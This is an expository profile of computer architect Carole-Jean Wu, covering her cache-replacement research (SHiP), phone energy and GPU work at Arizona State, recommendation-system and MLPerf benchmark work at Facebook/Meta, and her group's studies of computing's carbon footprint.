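# Carole-Jean Wu: from computer architecture at Princeton to AI research at Meta

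## Princeton and Arizona State: memory, energy and heat

Carole-Jean Wu is a computer architect and Director of AI Research at Meta, where she leads a team that works on systems and machine learning. She earned her doctorate at Princeton University and was a tenured professor at Arizona State University (ASU) before she moved to industry. She first studied how long software takes to run, then how much battery charge it uses and heat it generates, and later the carbon emissions from running it.

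Computer architecture is the design of processors, memory and the connections between them, and of how software uses them. Much of the field follows from the fact that a processor can compute much faster than its main memory can supply data. Architects work around this with caches, which are small, fast memories on or near the processor that hold copies of data the program will probably need again. If the data is in the cache when the program needs it (a hit), the processor carries on almost at once, and if not (a miss), it has to wait for a slower memory. Chips have several levels of cache, each bigger and slower than the one before. The cores, which are the separate processing units on a chip, usually share the last level. *SHiP* (Wu, Jaleel and colleagues, 2011) simulated a machine in which the nearest cache took 1 clock cycle to access, the next 10, the last 30, and main memory 200.

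Machine learning, Wu's later field, has the same bottleneck. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs the trained model to produce an output each time a user makes a request. Both require moving large amounts of data between memory and processor, so Wu's doctoral work on caches is relevant to AI.

### From Cornell to Arizona

Wu earned a bachelor's degree in electrical and computer engineering at Cornell University, then a master's in 2008 and a doctorate in 2012 at Princeton, both in electrical engineering. Arizona State University's *Energy-efficient computing work earns science foundation's support* gives these dates and also mentions internships at Intel, Google and IBM and an Intel fellowship for 2011–12. Princeton's list of former students of Margaret Martonosi, Wu's adviser, gives the same year for the doctorate. It also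 lists David Brooks, later a frequent co-author of Wu's, eleven years before her.

Wu joined ASU in 2012, the year she graduated. She was still an assistant professor in April 2017, so she presumably received tenure after that. Her homepage mentions the tenure but gives no date.

Her publications with Martonosi start with a 2008 workshop paper that compared ways of managing the space in a shared cache, where programs can push out each other's useful data. Wu and Martonosi (2011) pointed out in *Characterization and dynamic mitigation of intra-application cache interference* that a program can also push out its own useful data. Some of this interference comes from the operating system, and some comes from prefetches, which are data the hardware fetches early because it predicts the program will need them, and from the lookups that translate the program's addresses into physical ones.

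### Deciding what to keep

A cache in use is normally full, so each new line (the fixed-size block in which caches store data) has to replace an old one. The usual rule, least recently used (LRU), replaces the line that has gone longest without use. This works well when a program soon returns to data it has just used, as programs often do, but not when something on the chip reads a long run of data exactly once.

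In a simple example, two programs share a cache that holds four lines. The first program reads lines A and B twice, then pauses. The second then streams through eight lines of video, 1 to 8, reading each once. Under LRU, which evicts the least recently used line, lines 1 and 2 fill the two free places, lines 3 and 4 replace A and B, and lines 5 to 8 replace lines 1 to 4. When the first program needs A and B again, both are gone and the cache is full of video that won't be read again. If this cycle repeats, the first program waits for main memory twice in every round, although everything it needs would fit in half the cache.

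SHiP, short for Signature-based Hit Predictor, was Wu's answer to this. She did a large part of the work as an intern at Intel. Six people signed the paper: Wu, Aamer Jaleel, Will Hasenplaugh, Martonosi, Simon Steely and Joel Emer. (Her homepage leaves Hasenplaugh off SHiP and adds the name to a companion paper, PACMan. The SHiP paper itself settles the first point, and the Martonosi Research Group's *Publications* has PACMan without Hasenplaugh.)

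The idea is that the instruction that fetched a line is a good clue to whether the line will be used again. For example, every time code that plays video runs, it fetches data that won't be needed again. The hardware can learn this pattern.

1. When a line enters the cache, the hardware stores two extra items with it. One is a signature, which in the main version is a 14-bit code computed from the address of the instruction that fetched the line. The other is a single "outcome" bit, which starts at zero.
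2. A separate table holds about 16,000 small counters, one for each possible signature. Each counter runs from 0 to 7 and stops at either end.
3. If the program reads the line again, the outcome bit becomes one and the counter for that signature goes up by one. If the line leaves the cache without any reuse, the counter goes down by one.
4. When a new line arrives, the hardware looks up the counter for its signature. At zero, the line gets the lowest priority and will be among the first to leave. At any other value it gets the ordinary priority for newcomers.

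Wu and colleagues set the priorities with an existing scheme that Jaleel had helped design. Each cache line has a number from 0 to 3. A line at 3 is evicted next, and a hit resets a line's number to 0. The original scheme starts every new line at 2. SHiP starts it at 3 instead if the counter is zero, and leaves the rest of the scheme unchanged.

In the example, each video line that leaves the cache without being reused lowers the video code's counter by one, until the counter reaches zero. After that, each new video line enters with a value of 3 and replaces another video line, while A and B stay in the cache because their hits have reset their values to 0. In a cache of this size, the older scheme alone would have protected A and B against a stream of at most (4 − 2) × 3 = 6 lines, so eight lines of video would have evicted them.

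SHiP credits a line's reuse to the instruction that brought the line in, even if a different instruction rereads it. This helps with gemsFDTD, a program from the SPEC benchmark suite, in which one instruction loads four lines and another rereads them after so much other traffic that LRU would already have discarded them. SHiP learns that lines loaded by the first instruction are worth keeping, so they are still in the cache when the program needs them.

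The predictor is also designed to err toward keeping cache lines, because throwing out a useful line slows the program down, while keeping a useless one only forgoes a possible gain. It gives the lowest priority to about 78% of data references and is right about 98% of those. Only 39% of the lines it tries to keep are reused.

### How much did it help?

Wu and colleagues tested SHiP in a simulator, with a cache hierarchy modelled on Intel's Core i7. They ran 24 programs (games and multimedia, server software, and SPEC benchmarks) for 250 million instructions each, using a 1 MB last-level cache, and 161 mixes of four programs on four cores that shared 4 MB. SHiP beat LRU by an average of 9.7% on single programs and 11.2% on the mixes. The best of three rival policies beat LRU by 6.9% on single programs. SHiP's 9.7% gain came with signatures based on the instruction. The gain was 9.4% with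 signatures based on the recent pattern of instructions and 7.7% with signatures based on the region of memory.

These programs had a lot to gain, though, because the team had picked ones whose performance doubles when the cache grows from 1 MB to 16 MB. A smaller version of SHiP, which needs 10 KB of storage instead of 42 KB, gained 9.0% on the 24 programs but only 3.6% across all the applications in the study. A larger cache also leaves less room for improvement, and the average gain fell to 3.2% when the cores shared 32 MB. The worst cases may be more informative than the averages. The smaller version's worst result was still a 2% gain over LRU, while each of the rivals slowed some program down, by between 5% and 13%.

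About a decade later, Shah, Jain and Lin measured SHiP again in *Effective Mimicry of Belady's MIN Policy*, alongside their own policy, Mockingjay. SHiP's gains over LRU were smaller this time, at 3.4% on one core and 7.6% on four with prefetching off. Mockingjay gained 5.7% and 15.2%.

Almost everything about this test was different from SHiP's, so the result should not be read as a failed replication. It used a newer simulator and 33 programs from two generations of SPEC and a suite of graph algorithms. A program qualified if it had more than one miss per thousand instructions, which is a much lower bar than a doubling of performance. Each core had 2 MB of last-level cache, twice what SHiP's test allowed. The simulated processor could also keep 352 instructions in progress at once, against 128 in the older test, so it probably had more work to do during a miss.

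Shah and colleagues also simulated Belady's MIN, a policy from 1966 that always throws out the line whose next use is furthest in the future. No chip can run it, since it requires knowing the future, but it gives an upper limit on the possible gain. On one core it beat LRU by 6.0%, so a gain of 9.7% was impossible on the programs in their test. SHiP achieved more than half of the possible gain.

SHiP has a real limitation because it sorts cache lines into only two classes. A small error moves a line from one class to the other, and SHiP can't rank lines within the same class. Mockingjay can rank them because it predicts how long it will be until each line's next use.

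PACMan appeared at the same conference as SHiP in December 2011. It dealt with managing caches alongside prefetching, one of the sources of interference that Wu and Martonosi had described that spring.

### Waste heat, phones and graphics processors

At ASU, Wu shifted her focus from the time processors lose to the energy they lose as heat. A phone has no fan to cool its processor, so the chip runs hotter, draws more power and drains the battery. Wu described her idea to Arizona State University as "why don't we make use of the heat?" In 2013, the nonprofit Science Foundation Arizona funded it with $100,000 a year for two years.

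A thermoelectric generator produces a voltage when one side is hotter than the other. Wu proposed putting one between the processor and its heat sink, the metal block that carries heat away. According to Arizona State University's *ASU engineer makes strides in sustainable computing*, she calculated that generators already on the market could recover up to 1 watt. But the generator also acts as insulation. If it covers a part of the chip that runs above 75 °C, that part will probably pass 100 °C, which is hot enough to do damage. The best place for it is therefore over a part that runs at 60 °C or below, typically the cache. With the mechanical engineer Patrick Phelan and the doctoral student Soochan Lee, Wu then looked at using the recovered power to run small thermoelectric coolers over the hot spots.

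One watt is small compared with what a desktop processor draws. The same ASU article includes a projection of about 50% power savings for major data centers, which is hard to believe on this evidence. The projection depends on better control of fans and processor speeds, and the team was still designing its prototype.

Wu also worked on how fast a phone needs to be. If a web page loads before the user gets impatient, loading it any faster only wastes battery. But load times vary a lot, so a phone that slows its processor to save energy will sometimes keep the user waiting. Benjamin Gaudette, a doctoral student whom Wu advised with Sarma Vrudhula, worked on this trade-off. Their joint 2016 paper treats it as a matter of probability, in which the phone should save energy while still meeting its target often enough. Wu's group also put together MobileBench, a set of test programs for phones.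 Shingari's 2016 master's thesis, *Memory interference characterization and mitigation for heterogeneous smartphones*, took the problem Wu had studied at Princeton and examined it on phones, where different kinds of processor compete for the same memory.

In April 2017 the National Science Foundation gave Wu a CAREER award, its grant for promising early-career faculty, worth $450,000 over five years. Arizona State University's *User satisfaction* (2017) describes the project as managing a phone's performance by what its user notices, both how long they wait and how warm the phone feels. Wu argued that earlier work had overlooked how much the performance of phone software varies. She also saw an opportunity in the fact that people use phones in short bursts. This makes some cooling methods practical that would not work in a desktop or a server, presumably because the cooler has time to recover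 between bursts.

The third line of work concerned graphics processors, or GPUs, which run thousands of small tasks in parallel and are now used for most AI training. A GPU handles its tasks in groups called "warps", and a job can finish only when its slowest warp does. Shin-Ying Lee, who completed a doctorate under Wu in 2017, worked with her on schedulers that find the slow warps and favor them. The first version, in 2014, gave these warps priority for running. The second, developed with Akhil Arunkumar in 2015, also gave them priority in the cache. Like SHiP, it chose which data to keep there, but it used a different test.

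Arunkumar, who graduated in 2018, went on to work on larger designs. The best known is a GPU made of several smaller chips in one package, so that computing power can keep increasing when a single chip can't get any larger. Data must then travel between chips, so where it is stored matters even more. Jaleel, Wu's co-author from her Intel days, also co-authored the 2017 paper on this design. Wu's last doctoral student at ASU, Jhe-Yu Liou, whom she advised with Stephanie Forrest, finished in 2023, years after Wu had joined Facebook. Liou's thesis was on automatically optimizing GPU programs.

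## Facebook: recommendation models and the MLPerf benchmarks

Wu was working at Facebook (now Meta) by 2018, the year her homepage gives for her first doctoral researcher there. She seems to have held both this job and her post at ASU for about two years. A postdoctoral researcher, Young-Geun Kim, worked with her in Arizona in 2019 and 2020. A biography from about 2020 by the Embedded Vision Summit, a computer-vision conference, describes her as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the company's AI laboratory, who "holds tenure from ASU". A later profile by HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, calls her a former associate professor at ASU.

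Her biographies don't give a reason for the move. Meta's *Carole-Jean Wu* mentions that her research "pivoted" to running machine learning at scale. She may have moved partly because few people outside the largest internet companies could measure how a recommendation system behaves under real traffic. That behavior became one of her main subjects at Facebook.

### Colleagues from Harvard

David Brooks, a computer science professor at Harvard, arrived at Facebook before Wu. His CV lists a visiting post in the company's AI infrastructure group from July 2017 to July 2020, and another in FAIR's systems and machine learning group from 2021 to 2023. Like Wu, he did his doctorate under Martonosi at Princeton.

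Udit Gupta, a Harvard doctoral researcher, worked with Wu at Facebook from 2018 to 2022, stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher until 2023, and is now an assistant professor at Cornell Tech. Gu-Yeon Wei, also of Harvard, co-authored many of the papers that followed, including the group's later work on carbon emissions. Kim Hazelwood of Facebook was first author, and Brooks a co-author, of a 2018 paper on the data centers that run the company's machine learning. Wu's group built on it, and one of its findings was that recommendation needed more than ten times the inference capacity of common vision and language tasks.

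Wu's first big paper at Facebook was about phones, which she had already studied at ASU. *Machine Learning at Facebook: Understanding Inference at the Edge* appeared in February 2019. Wu was the first of its 26 authors, who included Brooks and Hazelwood. "The edge" means users' own devices rather than the company's data centers.

### Why recommendation is hard on a computer

A recommendation model estimates how likely a user is to click on an item, such as a post. Its inputs are either numbers, such as the user's age, or categories with a huge number of possible values, such as which of millions of videos the user has watched.

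The model handles the categories with embedding tables. A table has one row for each possible value, such as a video, and each row is a short list of numbers (typically 32 or 64) that the model learned in training. If the user has watched five videos, the processor fetches those five rows and adds them together. It then joins the result to the other inputs and passes everything through dense layers, which are mostly matrix multiplication, to get the probability of a click.

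The arithmetic in the lookup is trivial, but the rows can be anywhere in a table of several gigabytes. In *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2019) measured how much computation a lookup does relative to the memory it reads. Each number in a row takes four bytes and goes into one addition, so a lookup does 0.25 operations per byte. A dense layer does 18, and a convolutional layer does 141. Convolutional layers are used in image-recognition models. Lookups also miss the last-level cache about 8 times per thousand instructions, compared with 0.2 for a dense layer.

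A better replacement policy like SHiP would not help much here. Most of these misses are compulsory, meaning that the program is reading the data for the first time, so no replacement policy, not even Belady's MIN, can prevent them.

The group presented the paper at a conference in February 2020. They had found that recommendation took up about 79% of the processor cycles used for AI inference in one of Facebook's data centers. Three classes of model accounted for 65%. Facebook ranks posts in two steps. A light model first narrows down thousands of candidates, and heavier models then pick the few dozen the user sees.

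| Class | Typical use | Size of embedding tables | Time to score one item | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC1 | First filtering | 100 MB | 0.04 ms | 61% matrix multiplication, 20% lookups |
| RMC2 | Ranking with many categories | 10 GB | 0.30 ms | 80% lookups |
| RMC3 | Ranking social media posts | 1 GB | 0.60 ms | Over 96% matrix multiplication |

The last column matters most to chip designers. At the time, most AI accelerators sped up matrix multiplication, but lookups take 80% of RMC2's running time. Even if such a chip did everything else instantly, the model would run only 1.25 times as fast. The same chip would speed up RMC3 far more.

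The choice of CPU matters too. Intel's Broadwell was faster than the newer Skylake on small batches because its clock runs faster. Skylake was faster on large batches, which kept its wider arithmetic units busy, and it also performed better when many models shared a server. Broadwell's shared last-level cache keeps a copy of everything in each core's private cache, and when the shared copy is evicted, the core loses its own copy too, even if it still needs it. Jaleel, Steely and Emer, three of Wu's co-authors on SHiP, had written about this problem in 2010.

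Nobody outside Facebook can check the 79% figure, and Gupta and colleagues gave many of the models' dimensions only as ratios. But Facebook released synthetic models with the same general structure, so other researchers could at least test the claims about bottlenecks. The figures are also from 2019, and Meta's mix of work may be very different now.

### DeepRecSys: how to cut up a query

*DeepRecSys* (Gupta, Hsia and colleagues, 2020), with Wu as the last author, is about how to schedule recommendation queries in a data center. Each query consists of one user and a list of up to 1,000 items to score. Query sizes at Facebook were more uneven than the usual statistical models of web traffic assume, and the largest quarter of queries used nearly half of the processing time.

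Each service also has a latency limit. In this study, 95% of queries had to finish within a set time, from 5 to 400 milliseconds depending on the model. The aim is to handle as many queries per second as possible within that limit.

The scheduler can divide a query into pieces and give each to a different core. Small pieces finish sooner, but they underuse the units that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and they tie up more cores. On a server with 40 cores, the standard rule in the comparison splits the largest possible query, 1,000 items, evenly across all of them, so each core gets 25 items and the whole server works on one query. With pieces of up to 256 items, the same query needs only four cores, and the other 36 can work on other users' queries. The large query takes longer, but this doesn't matter if it still meets the time limit.

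Models dominated by lookups did best with pieces of up to 1,024 items when the limit was loose, while Google's Wide & Deep, which has heavier dense layers, did best at 128. DeepRecSys finds the best size by starting with one item per piece and increasing the number until the server handles fewer queries per second or too many queries run late. If the server has a GPU, the scheduler then searches the same way for the query size above which it sends queries to the GPU.

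Across eight models from the research literature and from companies including Google, Facebook and Alibaba, throughput on CPUs rose by a factor of 1.7 under the tightest limits, 2.1 under medium ones and 2.7 under the loosest. Adding a GPU raised these factors to 4.0, 5.1 and 5.8. The GPU results are less solid because Gupta and colleagues simulated them from measurements on a single Nvidia card. For some of the models with heavy lookups, the GPU increased queries per second but lowered queries per watt.

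The group then tried different piece sizes for 24 hours on hundreds of machines serving live traffic. The time within which 95% of queries finished fell by a factor of 1.39, or 28%, and the time for 99% fell by a factor of 1.31, or 24%. The abstract's figure of "over 30% latency reduction" is therefore a bit generous, but the result is still good for a change that needs no new hardware. The comparison was with a fixed rule, though, so it doesn't show how DeepRecSys would perform against another adaptive scheduler.

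### What a fair benchmark has to fix

By 2019 more than 100 companies were building chips for inference, and each could choose the test that made its own product look best. Researchers from industry and universities had met in early 2018 to propose a common benchmark, as Peter Mattson, Naveen Kumar and Cliff Young recall in Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020). This became MLPerf, which first covered training and later added inference. Wu co-chaired the inference benchmark.

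*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a speed test for inference that fixes the exact model, its trained parameters, the data, the minimum accuracy and how requests arrive. Vendors choose the hardware, the software, the order of operations, the batch size and, from an approved list, the number format. Without a minimum accuracy, a vendor could gain speed by giving less accurate answers, since giving up a few percent of accuracy can cut the computation by a factor of 5 to 10. The test also fixes the model because two image classifiers that are both right about 79% of the time can differ twofold in the computation they need. It specifies the exact network because several slightly different ones are called "ResNet-50".

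The first version had five models: two for classifying images, two for finding objects in images and one for translation. Most had to stay within 1% of the accuracy of the reference model, which uses 32-bit numbers. For example, the reference ResNet-50 classifies 76.46% of images correctly, so a submission needed about 75.7%. The light image classifier had a 2% margin because it loses more accuracy with 8-bit numbers.

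The way requests arrive matters as much as the model. Reddi and colleagues consulted MLPerf's members, who include both buyers and sellers of hardware, and settled on four scenarios for how requests arrive.

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One at a time, each after the last one finishes | Time within which 90% finish | Autocomplete on a phone |
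| Multistream | Several inputs together at fixed intervals | Number of inputs the system can keep up with | A car with several cameras |
| Server | At random moments | Requests per second within a latency limit | A translation website |
| Offline | All at once | Inputs per second | Sorting a photo collection |

Like the measure used in DeepRecSys, the server score is throughput under a latency limit. For the vision models, no more than 1% of requests may be late. The number of requests needed to check this comes from the formula pollsters use to choose a sample size. Estimating a 99% on-time rate to within 0.05 percentage points, with 99% confidence, takes 2.576² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0005², or about 263,000 requests, which MLPerf rounds up to 270,336.

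The first round, in October 2019, drew more than 600 submissions from 14 organizations. The submissions covered over 30 systems, from phones to data-center machines, and the fastest was about 10,000 times as fast as the slowest. Of the results, 595 passed review, including 166 in the closed division, where everyone runs the same model under the same rules. The other 429 were in the open division, where vendors may change or retrain the model and set their own accuracy target, so their results aren't directly comparable.

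A single throughput figure for each system would be misleading, as one comparison from the closed division shows. Chips are most efficient when they process many inputs together, which is easy offline because all the inputs are available from the start. In the server scenario, inputs arrive one by one, and a system that waits to fill a batch may miss the time limit. Reddi and colleagues compared 11 systems, identified only by letter, and all of them were slower in the server scenario. On the vision models, system A lost only about 10% of its throughput, while system B lost about half or more. If both could classify 10,000 images a second offline, either would suit a buyer with a photo archive, but someone running a website would get about 9,000 a second from A and at most 5,000 from B. A's loss was larger on translation, at as much as 40%.

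### Tuning for the test

Vendors could build for the benchmark instead of for their customers, and MLPerf's rules ban the crudest ways of doing this. In the closed division, vendors may not retrain the model or prune it (remove parts to make it smaller). They also may not reuse stored answers, or exploit knowledge of the test data or the order of requests. MLPerf supplies the program that sends the requests and times the answers, so vendors don't measure their own performance.

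MLPerf also checks for violations. One audit compares a run with repeated inputs to a run without any, and if the first is much faster, the system is probably reusing answers. Another changes the random seed that determines the sequence of requests. A third records a random sample of the system's answers during the speed test, to catch a system that is accurate only in the accuracy test. Submitters must also publish their code and logs for others to review. In the first round, reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results. Some were misreadings of the rules rather than attempts to cheat, but the number of problems suggests that unaudited results shouldn't be trusted much.

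The MLPerf rules intentionally allow a company to spend months making five known models fast. Vendors can also enter only the tests that suit them, whereas SPEC requires the whole set. Some rules make the test less realistic. For example, MLPerf forbids systems from storing and reusing answers, as Google Translate does for phrases like "I love you", because the benchmark's data sets are small enough for a large system to memorize whole. A good MLPerf score is therefore reliable evidence of what a system can do on the tested model after expert tuning, but weaker evidence about anything else.

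MLPerf does not combine results into an overall score, since any weighting of vision against translation would be arbitrary. This leaves readers with more work to do. By September 2022 a round had 5,300 results from 21 organizations, and making sense of them had become more complicated, according to HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel's Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (2022). Models also go out of date, and according to AIwire (2025), the organizers have been adding new tests faster to keep up.

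The first round of MLPerf's inference benchmark had no recommendation model, even though Wu co-chaired it and recommendation took up most of Facebook's inference. Reddi and colleagues attributed the omission to limited resources and the need to move quickly. MLPerf's training benchmark had included a recommendation model, but Gupta and colleagues had criticized it as far too small, with orders of magnitude fewer embeddings than production models, and MLPerf dropped it. Wu chaired the advisory board that worked on a better one. *Developing a Recommendation Benchmark for MLPerf Training and Inference* (Wu, Burke, Chi and colleagues, 2020) set out a proposal after discussions with people from Intel, Nvidia, Google, Facebook and Harvard. Facebook had an interest in the outcome because its open-source model, DLRM, was one of those the inference group hoped to add.

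### MLCommons and Wu's roles

On December 3, 2020, the people behind MLPerf launched MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that took over the benchmarks and added public data sets and shared tools. MLPerf had collected over 2,000 results by then. MLCommons had more than 50 founding members (MLCommons, 2021), and its founding board included representatives from Alibaba, Facebook AI, Google and Nvidia, and Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard. Mattson was president and David Kanter was executive director.

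Reddi is the first author of the inference paper, and Wu is the sixth of 47. More than 200 engineers and practitioners contributed to the inference benchmark, and Kanter credited Christine Cheng of Intel with starting it. Wu also co-authored the paper on the training benchmark, which Mattson led.

Wu's homepage lists her as a founding member, vice president and board director of MLCommons. It uses the past tense for her roles as chair of the MLPerf recommendation board and co-chair of the MLPerf inference benchmark. Meta's profile still lists her in both chairs, but it also calls her a research scientist, so the text is clearly old. UCSB Institute for Energy Efficiency's *Carole-Jean Wu*, which mentions a 2025 award, also lists her as a vice president but not as a board director. She has therefore given up both chairs and is probably still a vice president in 2026, but her board seat is less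 certain.

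## Counting the carbon footprint of computing

Wu had been trying to save energy since her years in Arizona. Her 2013 paper on recovering processor heat, which she lists among her honored work, has "sustainable computing" in its title, but it dealt with power rather than emissions. Around 2020, she and the Harvard researchers she had worked with on recommendation models began to count greenhouse gases as well. Saving energy and cutting emissions aren't always the same thing, because manufacturing a chip emits greenhouse gases before the chip is used.

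The carbon footprint of hardware includes operational carbon, the emissions from the energy it uses while running, and embodied carbon, the emissions from making it, including its materials and transport. Engineers can estimate operational carbon fairly easily by measuring the electricity used and multiplying it by its carbon intensity, the emissions per kilowatt-hour, which is about 11 grams of CO2 for wind, 490 for gas and 820 for coal. They can't measure embodied carbon with a meter, and Wu and Gupta (2022) argued in *Designing low-carbon computers with an architectural carbon modeling tool* that engineers need to measure a footprint before they can optimize it.

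Gupta, Elgamal and colleagues (2022), in *ACT*, with Wu as the last author, put both kinds of carbon into one formula:

total = energy used × carbon intensity + embodied carbon × (time in use ÷ hardware lifetime)

The last term assigns each job its share of the manufacturing emissions. For example, a hypothetical server with 1,000 kg of embodied carbon, a four-year life and an average draw of 500 watts uses 4,380 kWh a year.

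| Emissions per year | Grid at 0.4 kg per kWh | Grid at 0.02 kg per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied | 250 kg | 250 kg |
| Operational | 1,752 kg | 88 kg |
| Embodied share | about 12% | about 74% |

The best way to cut emissions therefore depends on the grid. A change that lowers the server's power by 10% saves 175 kg a year on the first grid but only 9 kg on the second. Keeping the server for six years instead of four saves 83 kg a year on either grid, which is 4% of the total on the first and 25% on the second. (This assumes that a new server would be no more efficient than the old one.)

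### Has manufacturing overtaken use?

In *Chasing Carbon*, Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2020) argued that manufacturing had already become the larger source of carbon emissions for modern phones and data centers. Wu was again the last author, and the group presented the paper at a conference in 2021. Their data came from the sustainability reports of eight companies, including Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and the chipmaker TSMC, and from environmental reports on more than 30 consumer products.

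Apple reported emissions of 25 million tonnes for 2019. Manufacturing accounted for 74% of this. Making chips alone accounted for about 33%, more than the 19% from customers' use of the devices. Manufacturing was a smaller share of the footprint for products that stay plugged in, at about 40% for a home assistant and 50% for a desktop computer.

The paper also reports that manufacturing's share of an iPhone's lifetime emissions rose from 49% for the 3GS to 86% for the iPhone 11. The exact shares are uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere gives 40% for the 3GS and 75% for the 2018 iPhone XR, and *ACT* later gave 45% for the early iPhone and 79% for the iPhone 11. All three sets of figures show a large rise, though, and an iPhone's total footprint also grew over those generations.

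Gupta and colleagues measured the power a Google Pixel 3 phone used while classifying images, then calculated how long it would have to run before its electricity use caused as much carbon emissions as making its chips. Running MobileNet v3, an efficient image classifier, nonstop, the phone's CPU would take 350 days. Its digital signal processor, which uses less energy for the same job, would take nearly 1,200 days, longer than the phone's expected life of about 1,100 days. Since no one classifies images nonstop on a phone, making the classifier even more efficient would barely change the phone's total footprint. The calculation assumes average US electricity and that chips account for half of the phone's production emissions.

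For data centers, the group used the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most large companies follow. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions from its supply chain. Facebook reported 5.8 million tonnes under Scope 3 in 2019 and 252,000 tonnes under Scope 2, a ratio of 23 to 1. Google's ratio in 2018 was about 21 to 1.

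These ratios overstate the emissions from construction and hardware, because Scope 3 also includes things like business travel. Construction and hardware made up at most 48% of Facebook's Scope 3, or about 2.8 million tonnes, which is still 11 times its Scope 2. Scope 3 figures also depend on how much a company discloses. Google's rose fivefold in one year while its data centers' energy use rose by 30%, and Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the jump to Google reporting more of its hardware. They advised treating published Scope 3 figures as a lower bound.

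### What Facebook's AI emitted

Company totals don't show how much of the footprint comes from AI. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) examined AI's footprint at Meta. Earlier estimates had mostly covered the training of one large model, but this study covered the whole process, from storing and loading data through experiments and training to inference.

Across Meta's AI infrastructure, experiments took about 10% of the power capacity, training 20% and inference 70%. This split leaves out data, which took 31% of the energy for one recommendation model, while experiments and training together took 29% and inference 40%. The group also estimated operational emissions for six production models, five for recommendation and one for translation. On average, a model emitted 1.8 times as much as training Meena, a Google chatbot, and about a third as much as training GPT-3.

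Engineers cut the power needed for the translation model by a factor of about 810. Storing and reusing common results reduced it by a factor of 6.7, moving from CPUs to GPUs by 10.1, using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers by 2.4, and improving the GPU code by 5. Across all of Meta's AI, optimization saved about 20% of operational power every six months.

Demand grew faster than efficiency. Recommendation models became 20 times as large between 2019 and 2021, and within 18 months Meta's capacity for training grew 2.9-fold and its capacity for inference 2.5-fold. With constant demand, four rounds of 20% savings would have cut power by 59% in two years. Wu and colleagues reported a net reduction of 28.5% (25.8% in another passage), presumably relative to what Meta would have used without the optimizations, since they also reported that AI's total electricity demand kept rising. They called this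 rise an example of Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient leads people to use more of it.

They also found that most experiments on Meta's research cluster used only 30–50% of a GPU's capacity. An idle GPU has the same embodied carbon as a busy one, so low utilization means more embodied carbon for each useful result.

*Chasing Carbon* and *Sustainable AI* describe computing up to about 2021, before chatbots were widely used, so their percentages are a poor guide to Meta in 2026. Newer totals are hard to find, even for specialists. *CORDOBA*, by Elgamal, Carmean and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate for 2020 that puts the whole information and communication sector at 2.1–3.9% of global emissions.

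### Whose electricity counts?

The main objection to the claim about manufacturing is that it depends on an accounting choice. Location-based accounting uses the carbon intensity of the local grid. Market-based accounting credits a company for the renewable power it has contracted to buy, even if the electricity reaching its servers comes partly from gas. For the same hypothetical server on the same grid, the embodied share could be 12% under the first method and 74% under the second.

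Facebook's 23-to-1 ratio clearly depends on such credits. The company's data centers used over 7.17 million megawatt-hours in 2020. At 0.429 kg per kWh, the US average that *Sustainable AI* used for phones, this comes to about 3.1 million tonnes, compared with the 252,000 tonnes of Scope 2 emissions reported for 2019. This location-based figure would be roughly equal to the 2.8 million tonnes for construction and hardware. The calculation is rough because it mixes two years and applies a US average to every site, but only a huge error would bring back a ratio like 23 to 1.

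Wu's group explains both methods in *Chasing Carbon*, and *Sustainable AI* gives a location-based split for Meta's large AI tasks of roughly 30% embodied carbon (from manufacturing) and 70% operational. Embodied carbon became the larger part only when Wu and colleagues counted carbon-free energy such as solar. Their statement that it "is becoming the dominating source" of AI's footprint therefore holds only if the electricity is clean.

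Bashir, Irwin and colleagues, all at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, warned in *Sustainable Computing* (2022) that technology companies' accounts can make computing's emissions look like a solved problem, because the companies "understandably focus on their successes". They expected demand for computing to outgrow improvements in energy efficiency at some point, possibly by a wide margin. If they are right, it is too early to treat operational carbon as the smaller problem.

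Some of the best evidence for this warning came from Wu's own group. *Carbon Explorer* (Acun, Maeng and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens hour by hour at data centers that are "Net Zero" over a year. Suppose a data center draws a steady 1 megawatt and its owner pays for a solar farm that produces 3 megawatts for eight hours a day. The farm produces as much as the data center uses, 24 megawatt-hours a day, but solar power covers only a third of that use. The data center runs on the grid for the other 16 hours, and if that power comes from gas, generating it emits nearly 8 tonnes of CO2 a day.

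*Carbon Explorer* is a tool for deciding how to close this gap. The operator can buy more wind and solar power, install batteries, or delay work until clean power is available. Each option has its own embodied carbon, in the turbines, the batteries or the extra servers needed to catch up on delayed work. The tool takes hourly data on a site's power demand and its regional grid, and searches for the mix with the lowest total carbon footprint.

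Across Meta's 13 US sites, raising coverage from 95% to 99.9% with renewables alone took five times as much generating capacity as going from zero to 95%. The last few percent need so much capacity because they fall on the days with the least wind and sun. Batteries help a lot here. Delaying work raised coverage by 1–22%, depending on the region, but required 6–76% more servers. Acun and colleagues found the extra servers worthwhile if 40% of the work could wait, about the share of jobs that Google has reported can wait up to 24 hours.

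With all three methods, the best design covered over 99% of demand in every region except Oregon. *Chasing Carbon* had cited Facebook's data center in Prineville, Oregon, as an example of a site whose operational carbon had fallen to nearly zero by 2019. That was true with annual credits, but in the hourly analysis Oregon was the hardest region to supply with clean power.

### Estimating the carbon in a chip

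Data on manufacturing are weaker than data on electricity. The 30% figure in *Sustainable AI* rests on the assumption that a GPU server has the same embodied carbon as a high-end Apple Mac Pro desktop, because Wu and colleagues had no life-cycle analysis of a GPU server. They called the lack of such analyses an important problem for future work. Two years later, Clemm and Wimalawarne, working at the University of Tokyo, made an independent estimate for computing hardware in *Towards Green AI* (2024) and also called for more research on methods.

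*ACT* was the group's attempt to fill this gap. It estimates a processor's embodied carbon from its area and from data on how factories make chips:

embodied carbon = area × (factory's carbon intensity × energy per cm² + gases per cm² + materials per cm²) ÷ yield

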